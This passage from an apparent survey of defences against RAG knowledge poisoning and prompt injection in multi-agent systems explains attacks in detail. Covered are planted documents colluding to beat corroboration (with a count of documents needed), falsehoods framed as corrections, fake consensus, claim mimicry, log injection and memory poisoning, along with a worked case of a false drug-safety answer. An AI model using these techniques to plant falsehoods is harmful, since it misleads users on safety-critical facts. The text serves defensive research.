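For example, if the top answer leads by 5 and no score moves by more than 2, the lead can shrink to 1 but can't disappear. The planted text can then change the scores but not the answer. In *Cordon-MAS*, the undefended model rejected the attacker's claim on most of the Natural Questions items, although the planted documents were in its prompt.

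A more defensible version of the argument is that nobody knows how large ε can get. An attacker can keep rewriting a text to increase its effect, and a prompt sets no upper limit on that effect. RobustRAG does, because each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total probability. Removing the raw text from the answering model's input also limits the effect, but only the effect of the raw text itself. The Extractor still reads that text, so the case for Cordon-MAS depends on how much less an attacker can do through a claim card, which has to be measured.

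The argument also applies only to control by prompt. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues) changes the model's attention mechanism so that documents with low credibility scores remain available but have less influence. The system still needs a source for the scores, and an operator who uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't alter its attention.

### Reasoning models and current evidence

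Models trained to reason at length before answering might resist false text better, because they can compare documents and check them against what they know. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* cites simulations of social pressure in which such models went along with the majority only 3.13% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it is easier for a model to reject other agents' opinions on a question it can work out than to reject the only document about an unfamiliar fact.

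Reasoning may also make a model more receptive to a well-argued falsehood. *Sophisticated Deception Induces Misbelief*, an entry in the software company Promptfoo's database of attacks, describes larger and reasoning-specialised models as especially vulnerable to fabricated but logically coherent evidence. The entry is a secondary account, so it is better treated as a reason to test reasoning models than as a measure of how vulnerable they are.

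In tests, models from late 2026 differed widely in their use of unreliable sources. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) measured how often six models cited misinformation or conspiracy articles. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 24% of answers, and in 54% when its stored memory described the user as distrustful of mainstream media. With the same kind of memory, Fable 5.1 went from 6% to 20%, a change that could be due to chance. The three OpenAI models, which included GPT-6 Astra, never cited such an article. These figures aren't attack success rates, because a model may cite an article in order to dispute it.

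Adding more models doesn't necessarily correct a shared mistake. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), five agents read the same feed and accepted conclusions that it didn't support. A majority vote made their error the final decision, and a judge that could read the feed and all five explanations didn't reliably stop it either. A filter for false statements would have had nothing to remove, because the feed contained only true ones. RobustRAG partly avoids shared errors by giving each call a different passage, but its vote still fails if enough passages come from the attacker.

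## What survives when a document is reduced to claims or typed values

Text planted in a document can affect the output of the model that reads it, and in turn any agent that reads that output. Some designs therefore restrict what the first model can pass on. In Cordon-MAS it returns claim cards, and in FIDES its output can be as short as a yes or no. The protection depends on what an attacker can still get through that output.

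### How much each format can carry

An output with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible values. The table compares typical formats, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so each token of free text can carry up to about 16.6 bits.

| Output | Capacity in bits | Room for a command |
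|---|---|---|
| Free summary of 200 tokens | About 3,300 | Yes |
| Record with four text fields of 20 tokens | About 1,300 | Yes |
| Claim card with three text fields of five tokens | About 250 | A short one |
| Eight-digit number | 26.6 | No |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 3.5 | No |
| Choice from three options | 1.6 | No |
| Yes or no | 1 | No |

These are upper limits, since an attacker rarely controls every token. They measure how many messages an attacker can choose from, not how much damage each one does. For example, an attacker can't write an instruction in an eight-digit number, but can use one to put a false account number on an invoice.

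Another advantage of narrow formats is that ordinary software can check them, for example by confirming that a field holds a number from 0 to 10. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) compares language-model platforms with operating systems, where programs exchange typed messages and simple code can accept or reject a message without understanding it. Checking a natural-language message, such as a summary that might contain hidden instructions, requires considering its meaning, which takes another language model with the same weaknesses.

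### Constrained decoding and the order of types in FIDES

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. In constrained decoding, the software rules out any token that would break a required format, and the model picks from the rest. If the format is boolean, the model can only produce "true" or "false", even if a document tells it to write something else. The model still chooses which of the allowed values to produce.

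Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to use this technique for its quarantined model, and they added the output's type to its label. They order the types by capacity:

boolean ⊑ enumeration ⊑ string.

An enumeration is a choice from a fixed list, and the symbol ⊑ means that the type on the right can carry at least as much as the type on the left. The join works on both parts of the label, for example:

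(untrusted, boolean) ⊕ (trusted, string) = (untrusted, string).

Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might allow an untrusted boolean to influence a consequential action, because it gives outsiders only one bit of influence. In effect, such a policy endorses the value based on its type, without checking whether it is true.

Their example is a user who wants the agent to look for a meeting request in three e-mails and, if there is one, create a calendar event:

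1. The planner stores the e-mails in a variable.
2. The quarantined model reads them and returns a boolean for whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planner looks at the boolean.
4. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the event details into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

A strict policy would block the last step because the decision to create the event depends on untrusted e-mails. The lenient policy allows it because a boolean alone is unlikely to hijack the planner. Anyone who can e-mail the user can still get an event created with details they choose, but ordinary meeting requests also allow this.

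The join of two booleans is a boolean, so a conversation's type label is the same whether the planner has read one untrusted yes-or-no answer or 20. Together, 20 answers can carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages. A policy that relies on the one-bit limit therefore also has to limit the number of questions.

The AgentDojo results don't cover any of this. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they evaluated because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

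### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built and tested three agents around restricted types. In each, a quarantined agent reads untrusted text and a privileged agent chooses the actions. The quarantined agent may send the privileged one only integers, floating-point numbers, booleans and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. It can combine these in records and in lists, which the researchers keep short so that an attacker can't encode a longer message in them.

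The types were chosen because their values can't directly state a command such as "delete this file", rather than because they carry little information. An integer can carry far more information than a boolean, and a long enough integer could encode a sentence, so a developer should also limit its range.

| Agent | What the quarantined agent passes on | Attack success, undefended → defended | Tasks completed, undefended → defended |
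|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling | Meeting times from a fixed list | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | Type of bug, difficulty, and the files and lines involved | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, which gave the injected commands no way to reach the privileged agent. The task results are a better guide to where the method is practical. Reviews and meeting times fit easily into scores and lists, so the shopping and scheduling agents lost nothing. The bug-fixing agent, which used GPT-5.2, lost about a third of its successes because a written bug report often explains things that a list of line numbers can't.

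Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from their threat model and acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent it. A fake review that praises a bad product would correctly get a high score for supporting it. The shopping agent uses the median score, so one fake review among nine has little effect, but five can determine the result. A false bug report could likewise direct the repair agent to lines of code without bugs.

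### Separate agents in OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured separately how much protection comes from splitting an agent in two and how much comes from structured output. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents that use tools. In the split version, a reader agent reads the e-mails and can only store a summary. An actor agent can send e-mail but sees only that summary. With structured output, the summary is a JSON record with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

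The attacks came from a public challenge in which people tried to make an e-mail assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao ran 22,899 of them against a single agent using GPT-5-mini and kept the 649 that succeeded.

| Version | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent with structured output | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with structured output | 0 | 0% |

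Splitting the agent reduced successful attacks 323-fold, and structured output removed the last two. The 323-fold figure is probably too high, because the starting rate is 100% only because the researchers selected attacks that had worked. Some of those would likely have failed on a second try even without a defence. The drop from two successes to none is too small to show that structured output helped once the agents were separate. But chance can't explain the difference between 92 successes and two, so the separation clearly mattered more than the format.

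Injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the reader's summaries. Cheng and Tsao detected it by searching automatically for e-mail addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases. They let every summary through to measure the leak. They think the actor ignored this content because it arrived without its persuasive context. They didn't test attacks written to survive summarising, and the body summary is a free-text field that could carry one.

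The 63.7% is more relevant to knowledge poisoning than the 0%, because poisoning succeeds as soon as someone reads a false fact in the summary and believes it, whereas an injected command fails if the actor ignores it. The study didn't measure how often false facts get through.

### A false answer that fits in one bit

Suppose a user asks an agent whether two drugs are safe to take together. The combination is dangerous, but an attacker has planted a page stating that a recent trial found no interaction. The page contains no instructions. The agent works like FIDES, with a policy that accepts one untrusted bit:

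1. The planner searches for the two drugs and stores the results, including the planted page, in a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether the drugs are safe together and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The quarantined model relies on the planted page and returns "yes".
4. The software confirms that the answer is a boolean and gives it the label (untrusted, boolean).
5. The policy accepts the value, and the agent tells the user that the combination is safe. If it has the right tools, it might also approve a prescription.

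Every safeguard worked as designed, and the quarantined model's output may have accurately reflected the page. The attacker needed only one bit, which the policy allowed. Limiting capacity reduces the number of outcomes an attacker can choose from, but the danger depends on the worst of them. In the calendar example, a wrong bit causes at worst an unwanted appointment, so the same policy is reasonable there.

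Allowing the answer "unclear" can help in some cases. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents that uses a quarantined reader for bug reports. A program converts the reader's reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear", so a malicious report that takes over the reader can change only which of the three words comes out. In the drug example, "unclear" would be the right answer if the pages disagreed. But if the planted page were the only one on the subject, the reader would have no reason to choose "unclear".

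A narrow answer can also make a falsehood harder to notice. A written answer might include the name of the trial, a page citation and a note that another source disagrees, all of which the user could check. A bare "yes" leaves these out. The software can restore some of this information by listing the pages that the quarantined model read, since it can get that list without relying on the model's output.

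### Attacks on fixed labels and scores

Experiments confirm that an attacker can change a verdict even when the model can return only a verdict. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, had GPT-4o-mini analyse security logs. These logs record what intruders type, so an intruder can insert text by attempting a break-in. One attack invoked the authority of a security administrator who had approved the entry, and another imitated the end of the log, followed by a verdict of "benign".

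The table gives the share of 120 malicious entries on which each attack succeeded. In the third column, the prompt marked the log fields as untrusted data. In the last column, the software also limited the output to fixed labels or prewritten text.

| Attack and task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Fixed output as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, choosing a label | 68% | 15% | 33% |
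| Imitation verdict, choosing a label | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| Imitation verdict, writing a summary | 96% | 75% | 38% |

Fixed output helped with summaries, where the attacks had often worked by making the model leave out the intrusion or play it down. It didn't help with labels. Against false authority, it did worse than marking the fields alone, by more than the margin of error of 7 to 9 points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice pushes uncertain cases towards "benign", but they didn't test this. The model is old, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. The reason for the failure still applies, because a limit on the output takes effect only after the model has read the attacker's text.

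*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) tested whether persuasion could change the decisions of models built to return only a probability, an option or a score. In an earlier study, injected instructions got one of these models, TypeSafe's Jev, to make the attacker's chosen decision only 1.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues instead had a language model write comments arguing for a wrong decision, while another model rejected any comment that added a fact about the case, gave an order or claimed authority. For example, two comments presented the phrase "best enjoyed by frat boys", from a sarcastic film review, as praise, and Jev's rating moved from negative to neutral.

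Such comments reversed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and 47% to 67% of the correct decisions made by five other models. The attacker had some advantages, including up to ten comments and 100 queries per case, and could see the model's probabilities after each query. Even so, these rates are far higher than 1.8%. A model that can return only a score, and that almost never obeys planted commands, can still be easily misled into returning the wrong score.

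### Free text in claim cards

A claim card contains much less text than a document, but it is not a typed value in Jacob and colleagues' sense. Its entity, relation and object are all free strings, with no fixed vocabulary or stated length limit. *Cordon-MAS* describes its cards as stripped of rhetorical force, and its example does drop the phrase "Research demonstrates". However, the published prompt tells the Extractor to copy assertions "verbatim where possible" and not to paraphrase. The cards, as the paper describes them, also have a field for the text of the claim.

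An attacker can therefore choose much of the wording that reaches the Synthesizer by putting the persuasive part inside the assertion. The object of a card might be "sleep, according to the 2026 national guideline". A command can also be phrased as a fact, as in "the correct answer to this question is Coltsfoot". The Auditor may reject such a card, but that protection comes from the Auditor's judgement, not from the format.

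Two other fields give an attacker subtler influence. The Extractor rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 1, and under the looser version of the Gate's rule, a claim from a single source leads to a refusal only if this rating is low. The model has just read the planted text when it assigns the rating, so the text could influence it. The Extractor also fills in the source of each claim, and the published prompt gives it the retrieved documents together. An instruction hidden in one document could direct it to attribute the same claim to a second document, making the claim look independently supported. *Cordon-MAS* reports no test of this attack. The operator could prevent it by processing each document in a separate call and having ordinary software record the source.

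The researchers tested false claims written to look like properly extracted ones, an attack they call claim mimicry. The Auditor let 31.5% of these through, and 16.7% got past the whole pipeline. The paper also reports attack success rates of 6% on SciFact and 8% on Natural Questions, but the researchers calculated these by scaling the audit results rather than by measuring actual answers.

A stricter card would remove most of the attacker's freedom. *Cordon-MAS* already sorts common relations into five groups of synonyms, such as "causes" and "triggers", to compare claims. The Extractor could choose from these groups as a fixed list, and the software could restrict the entity to names in the question. A card could then not contain a command or an appeal to authority, but it could still contain "Coltsfoot supports sleep", whether or not it is true.

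### Whether labels can protect a judgement

Qu and colleagues define judgment integrity as the requirement that an agent's decision stay the same when someone adds text that doesn't change the correct answer. They consider it the least developed of their four security properties. Rules about instructions and data flow protect tool choices and arguments, which software can separate from untrusted text or track with labels. But an agent that reviews a paper or compares products has to read untrusted text, because that text is its evidence. None of the 11 defences they assessed fully provides judgment integrity. Five provide it partly, through methods that an attacker can get around, such as detecting injected prompts.

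A label policy can guarantee that outsiders' comments don't affect a decision when the other inputs are a trusted record and entries from authorised sources. For such cases, Wang and colleagues propose a defence called the Provenance Gate. The gate has the model decide from the record and the authorised entries alone, then returns that decision and holds back any change the comments would have caused. The researchers proved that the result never depends on the comments, which is non-interference applied to a decision. The gate blocked every attack they tried, needed at most one extra query and still accepted new facts from authorised sources.

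This works well for a support ticket if the trusted record contains everything needed to decide it. A system that answers questions from the open web gets all of its evidence from outsiders, so the gate would return the answer the model would have given without retrieval.

A true page and a false page from the same kind of source have the same label, so any policy that uses only labels must either let both influence the answer or block both. Judgment integrity requires distinguishing between them, so the system also needs an endorsement step that examines the content.

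The definition also doesn't settle whether a planted falsehood is a violation. The page about the two drugs could change the answer of a reasoner who knows only what is in the documents, but it wouldn't affect one who already knows the truth.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging a change only by its source. A new decision is legitimate if it follows from facts supplied by someone authorised to supply them, and otherwise it counts as manipulation. Software can enforce this rule because it never has to decide what is true. But the rule would block a correct warning about the drugs from a pharmacist who wasn't on the list of authorised sources.

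## Whether agreement between sources can certify a claim

Systems that answer from the open web often endorse a claim by corroboration, trusting it if several documents make it. The Auditor in Cordon-MAS works this way, as do many voting-based defences.

The rules for labels don't justify trusting a claim more because several sources agree on it. Under the join, a claim drawn from five untrusted documents is as untrusted as a claim drawn from one. Treating agreement as a reason for more trust assumes that the sources are independent and therefore unlikely to make the same mistake.

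### What independence adds

Suppose a publisher gives the correct dose of a drug 80% of the time and one particular wrong dose 5% of the time. When one publisher states a dose, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If three publishers each checked for themselves and agree, the odds rise by a factor of 16³ = 4,096. If two of them copied the third, the factor is only 16. If an attacker wrote all three pages, their agreement adds nothing, because the attacker could make any dose appear three times.

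The number of documents that support a claim matters less than the number of separate observations behind them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies this principle to a language model that grades the work of search agents. The grader traces each source to its "evidence root", the place where its support for the claim began. Reposts and paraphrases of one press release share a root and count once. Two sources count as independent if they rest on different interviews, measurements or datasets.

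The test works on honest sources that copy each other, but a planted page can describe an interview or measurement that never happened, and a grader given only the text would count it as a new root. Deduplication doesn't help much either. Mohanty and colleagues point out that a language model writes each planted text separately, so a filter for identical documents removes none of them.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the number of agreeing messages doesn't directly measure the strength of the evidence, because the agents that sent them may share a model family, a document collection or a tool. In its experiments, models gave a message more or less weight depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed that origin.

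### The risk score under collusion

Cordon-MAS multiplies a claim's influence by its lack of support, and certifies claims that score 0.45 or less. Suppose the system retrieves five documents about a drug, and an attacker planted four of them. Each planted claim has three of the four other sources on its side, so its support is 0.75. With an influence of 0.9,

R = 0.9 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.225,

and the Auditor certifies the false dose. No other document supports the genuine dose. With the same influence it would score 0.9, and the Auditor would reject it.

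The formula also shows how many documents an attacker needs. Let *k* be the number of planted documents and *g* the number of genuine ones, each making one claim about the drug. The support for a planted claim is

S = (*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1 + *g*).

At an influence of 0.9, the Auditor certifies a claim once S reaches 0.5. This happens when *k* is at least *g* + 1, so the attacker needs one more document than the genuine sources have. In practice, fewer documents might be enough, because removing one of several matching claims changes the answer less, which lowers the influence.

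A question often has few genuine sources. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* examined 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five texts were relevant, so three planted documents would outnumber the relevant ones.

### Adaptive attacks on Cordon-MAS

An adaptive attack is one designed by someone who knows how the defence works. *Cordon-MAS* tests three. Claim mimicry, described earlier, imitates the form of a properly extracted claim. Judge confusion plants evidence against the false claim along with stronger evidence for it, to mislead the Gate. Consistency collusion plants two or more documents that support each other.

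| Attack | Passed the Auditor | Gate allowed an answer | Passed the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency collusion | 70.3% | 82.7% | 63.3% |
| Judge confusion | 57.3% | 68.7% | 32.7% |
| Claim mimicry | 31.5% | 58.0% | 16.7% |

Collusion passed the audit 70.3% of the time and got through the whole pipeline on 63.3% of questions. The last column of the table probably shows how often false claims reached the Synthesizer. It may not show the share of final answers that repeated the falsehood, because the column is labeled "All Queries Certified" in a second version of the table.

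The same paper also gives much lower attack success rates for collusion, 8% on SciFact and 10% on Natural Questions. As with claim mimicry, the researchers scaled these from the audit results instead of measuring them. This assumes that a certified claim is as unlikely to change the answer under collusion as it was in the ordinary attack. But when several certified claims agree, the Synthesizer is likely to give the answer they support, so the 63.3% figure is a better measure of how exposed the system is.

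The Cordon-MAS paper compares the scaled figures with a debate between models, where collusion succeeded 30% and 26% of the time, and concludes that Cordon-MAS is two to four times as resistant. That comparison may also mix models, because the debate's starting rates match its GPT-4o results elsewhere in the paper, while those for Cordon-MAS match its DeepSeek-Chat results.

### The larger repeat on SciFact

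The larger SciFact test in *Cordon-MAS*, with 98 scored questions, measured the answers. Its plausibility check has the Auditor rate, from 0 to 1, how well each claim fits what the model learned in training. A claim rated below 0.3 gets a risk score of at least 0.7, so it is rejected no matter how many documents agree. If all the claims agree on something doubtful, each gets a risk score of at least 0.6, so it is withheld.

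| Attack on SciFact | Questions | Undefended | Original Auditor | With plausibility check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 50 | 62.0% | 2.0% | Not reported |
| Larger sample | 98 | 65.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 50 | 62.0% | 60.0% | 26.0% |

On the larger sample, the original Auditor certified almost every planted claim that reached it, and attacks succeeded 46.9% of the time. It had certified none in the main test, which used the same dataset. The plausibility check cut certification to 34.9% and attack success to 26.5% (95% confidence interval 18.8% to 36.0%).

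The researchers attribute most of the difference between the two samples to the choice of questions, because the new sample happened to retrieve more planted documents that agreed with each other. But if the true rate were 46.9%, the chance of at most one success in 50 random questions would be less than one in a billion. Sampling luck can't produce a gap this large, so something else about the two runs must have differed.

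The 2.0% may be due in large part to planted text that the Extractor never passed on. The main test had 40 extracted planted claims for 50 questions, while the repeat had 568 for 98, about seven times as many per question if both counts use the same unit. The unexplained "clean reference claims" in the audit prompt are another possible cause.

On Natural Questions, the larger sample gave 4.0% with the defence and 8.1% without it. With 99 questions, a difference of four answers could easily be due to chance.

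### Falsehoods presented as corrections

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces CorruptRAG, an attack designed to work without a majority of poisoned texts. Its basic version, CorruptRAG-AS, joins three parts into one text. The first repeats the question so that the retriever selects the text. The second describes the correct answer as an error found in many outdated documents. The third attributes the attacker's answer to the latest data. If the model relies on this text, it treats every source that disagrees as outdated, so agreement among genuine documents no longer counts against the false one. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that it also affects answers to related questions.

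*Cordon-MAS* tested this attack with five planted documents per question, so the test combined the framing with collusion. The original Auditor gave almost no protection on SciFact, where the attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 62% for the undefended system. The plausibility check reduced the success rate to 26%. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on five of 50 questions without the defence and on none with it, though the Gate blocked half of the questions.

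Counting sources might work well against a single text of this kind. The claim card would drop much of the story about outdated documents, and the genuine documents would not support the false claim. The researchers didn't test this. Counting sources would also reject a real correction on the day it appears. For example, a new safety notice contradicts every older page, and no other source has repeated it yet.

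### One document that cites many authorities

*ToxicRAG*, released in September 2026, describes an attack that fakes agreement between sources within a single document. By default, the document names 15 institutions that supposedly endorse the false answer. In the paper's example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The planted text acknowledges that cast lists named Greg Wise, but it describes newly catalogued studio contracts and reports that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

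The attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. The answering models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the Natural Questions collection held 115 to 127 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million. The researchers tested no defences.

Increasing the number of authorities from 5 to 25 made little difference. The experiment had no version without authorities, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from them and how much from the story of a correction.

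All of these institutions have one evidence root, the planted document. Cordon-MAS should handle this case correctly, because its matching rule ignores agreement between claims from the same document. A model that reads the text directly has no such rule and may treat the list as a consensus.

An attacker can also do the reverse and spread one falsehood thinly over several documents. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) give each of five planted documents a different task. One contains details chosen to make the false answer plausible, one links the question to related ideas, and one blurs the difference between the true and false answers. Another presents the false answer as background, and only the last states it fairly openly. In a paragraph of 120 words, about 24 serve the attack.

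The tests covered 108 combinations of retrievers, models and collections. The attack was more effective when the system retrieved more documents, because more of the attack's five documents then appeared together, and when a second database was also poisoned. More varied genuine material and stronger retrievers weakened it. Checking each document alone detects less here than in direct poisoning, so comparing documents is the more promising defence, but the attack targets that comparison too.

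### Agreement between models

Different models can agree on a false answer when they all read the same poisoned documents. Mohanty and colleagues had Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 answer from the same retrieved documents and accepted an answer that at least two of them gave. As planted text filled the context, agreement within the panel rose to 0.96 while attack success approached 99%. The system was supposed to retrieve again when the models disagreed, so their agreement kept this safeguard from triggering.

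The three companies trained their models separately, so when the models answer from memory, their errors may be fairly independent. But here the models all read the same poisoned evidence. RobustRAG's vote avoids this by giving each model call different passages, and Mohanty and colleagues now regard that separation as the real source of independence.

They also measured when comparison between documents starts to favour the attacker. Their system scores each document by how many of its words also occur in the others. Planted documents began to outscore genuine ones when they made up 21.4% of the results on Natural Questions, 25.1% on HotpotQA and 55.8% on MS MARCO. The researchers had expected this to happen at 50%.

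Planted texts written around one claim share more vocabulary than independent articles do, which could explain the low figures. But a formula based on this idea predicted a value below 21.4% for MS MARCO, so the researchers rejected it. An operator would have to measure the crossing point for each collection. With five retrieved documents from Natural Questions, one planted text is 20% of the context and two are 40%, both short of a majority. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with one planted text and 42% with two.

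### Fault-tolerant voting in SecureCollaRAG

Distributed computing has long dealt with participants that send false messages, known as Byzantine faults. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, apply the idea to RAG. Their system, SecureCollaRAG, works as follows:

1. It sends the question to several sources, such as hospitals with separate records, and each returns its five best documents.
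2. It builds a graph that links similar documents.
3. A trained neural network gives each document a credibility score from 0 to 1, using the text, the links and the source's past reliability.
4. A language model checks documents with middling scores for violations of common sense, and the network scores them again.
5. The answering model receives only documents above a threshold, and each source's reliability moves towards the average score of its documents.

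The system tolerates malicious sources if they make up less than 50% of all sources and act independently. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover collusion, the main threat to corroboration. If someone sets up four websites to repeat the same false dose, the guarantee doesn't apply, even if there are 100 honest sources.

The proof needs another assumption, that malicious and genuine documents form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. Let γ be the margin between the clusters and ε the probability that a document falls on the wrong side of it. The combined risk of accepting a bad document or rejecting a good one is then at most

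ε + (1 − ε)e^(−γ).

With ε = 0.05 and γ = 3, the bound is about 10%. If the clusters overlap heavily, ε is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

The evidence that poisoned texts form separate clusters comes from Zou and colleagues' attack, whose texts resemble each other because they share an aim. Wang and colleagues also designed an attack that makes small, varied changes to genuine documents, and their own plots show its texts mixed in with the genuine ones. The assumption of separate clusters is therefore weakest for more careful attackers.

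The table gives results with DeepSeek-V3. The undefended system also drew on several sources.

| Dataset and attack | Undefended | SecureCollaRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Medical notes, Zou and colleagues' attack | 78.8% | 5.2% |
| Medical notes, varied changes | 32.1% | 5.7% |
| Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues' attack | 72.9% | 16.1% |
| Natural Questions, varied changes | 65.0% | 27.1% |

These are large improvements, but the researchers had already trained the network on examples of the varied-changes attack. They also count every answer the judge marks wrong as a successful attack, including ordinary mistakes. No test had the malicious sources coordinate to defeat the vote.

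### The model's own knowledge as a second opinion

The plausibility check in Cordon-MAS draws on what the model learned in training, which the attacker can't edit. This explains why the check helped when all the documents agreed. The remaining 26% shows how far it falls short, even on scientific claims that a model might be expected to know something about.

The check fails on new facts. If a drug came onto the market last month, the model has no basis for preferring a dose of 10 mg to one of 50 mg, so either figure could pass. The model may also reject a true finding because it is surprising. *Cordon-MAS* doesn't report how many genuine claims the added check removes.

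An attacker can also choose a falsehood that fits what the model already believes. *RAGSentinel* lists this as a second way to defeat such checks, alongside gaps in the model's knowledge. In the experiments in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models likewise adopted another source's error more often when they already considered that answer likely. An attacker would thus do better to plant a common misconception than an absurd claim, and the plausibility check would rate the misconception highly.

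### Anchors outside the collection

*Cordon-MAS* accepts that no comparison within a collection can detect collusion once the attacker controls all the evidence the Auditor sees. It proposes adding outside information, such as cryptographic signatures, records of a source's authority or a verified knowledge base.

Signatures let the system count issuers instead of documents. If an attacker controls at most *f* of the issuers that an operator recognises, any claim made by *f* + 1 of them was made by at least one honest issuer. For example, an operator who expects at most one compromised publisher can require two publishers to make the same claim. This limit doesn't apply to unsigned web pages, because one person can write any number of them.

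The rule works only if the operator controls who counts as an issuer. If anyone can register a key, an attacker can register several. An insider with a valid key, the case that weakened Patil's first system, counts as one of the *f* dishonest issuers the rule tolerates. Honest issuers can also repeat the same poisoned press release, so the system still has to check where each of them got the claim.

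The labels must also come from somewhere the attacker can't reach. In Mohanty and colleagues' tests, the planted documents carried the tag "POISONED", which lowered their trust scores. The researchers call this unrealistic, since recognising planted documents is the problem the defence is supposed to solve. Even with the tag, when planted texts made up 80% of the results, one ranked first on 32% of Natural Questions items and 63% of HotpotQA items. This happened because the provenance score was only one part of a sum.

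Few pages on the open web have signatures. The search rank that Shen and colleagues use is a weaker basis for trust than a signature, but it is available for most pages.

A curated reference, such as an official list of drug doses, can settle a question without a vote among sources. If the list gives 10 mg, four planted pages that all give 50 mg don't matter. This works only if the list covers the question and is up to date. After a regulator lowers a dose, the Auditor would reject the genuine notice, just as it would a forged one, until someone updates the list.

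## Keeping labels attached across agents and stored memory

A signature or trust label on a claim helps only if it is still attached when an agent uses the claim. In a multi-agent system, the agent that acts on a claim often hasn't seen the source document and has only a summary that another agent wrote, sometimes days earlier.

### How a summary loses its label

Suppose a research agent reads a planted page that gives a false maximum dose for a drug. It writes "The maximum dose is 50 mg" and sends this to a writing agent. The page was untrusted, but the message is in the research agent's words, so the writing agent treats it as that agent's own finding. The research agent also saves the sentence in a shared memory. Three days later, when the planted page may no longer exist, another agent searches the memory for the drug and finds what looks like an established fact.

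The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls the first step in laundering a claim provenance loss. Later agents can still read the claim but can't tell whether it came from a web page, a user, a model's inference or an authorised policy. The claim has been laundered if it then appears to have more authority than its origin justifies. Checking the wording afterwards can't recover a source that a summary left out.

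By the join rule, the summary is as untrusted as the page. FIDES applies this rule within one agent's run, but here the label also has to travel with the message. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines the failure formally. Let *T*(*t*) be the set of security labels on a text *t*, and let φ be a rewriting by a language model. Laundering occurs when

*T*(φ(*t*)) ⊂ *T*(*t*),

which means that the rewritten text has lost at least one label although its meaning survives. In the paper's example, a note about a bug in the confidential "Project Titan" becomes a note about a "flagship project" and finally "Improved login security". Software that looks for the project's name would label the first version but not the last. Software that copies the label from input to output would label all three.

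### Poisoned memory

*AgentPoison* (2024) showed early on that an attacker can control an agent through its long-term memory or document collection. The attacker puts a few malicious examples in the store, and the agent retrieves them when a request contains a chosen trigger. The researchers attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. On average, the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the stored records malicious. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%.

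That attack starts with the examples already in the store, while more recent attacks reach the store through text that the agent reads. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three stages. The agent must write the attacker's information to memory, retrieve it for a later request, and change its behaviour because of it. The agent may store the information in different words, so a search for the original text can miss it.

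Attackers can often plant records in an agent's memory easily. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack called MINJA that did this 98.2% of the time using only queries to the agent. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the attacker's memory in 24 of 25 cases.

Getting the agent to use the memory is harder. The whole attack succeeded 41% to 74% of the time in tests of the model's behaviour, and 3% to 66% in tests of its actions, when a later request was close to the attacker's goal. It succeeded at most 5% of the time when the request was on a distant subject. This limits attacks meant to change everything an agent does, but a memory containing a false drug dose only needs to affect answers about that drug.

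The agent's design also affects how vulnerable it is to memory poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and instructions planted in one session influenced later sessions in both. Hermes was much more vulnerable. It has looser rules about what to save, and it copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry can influence the agent without matching the request.

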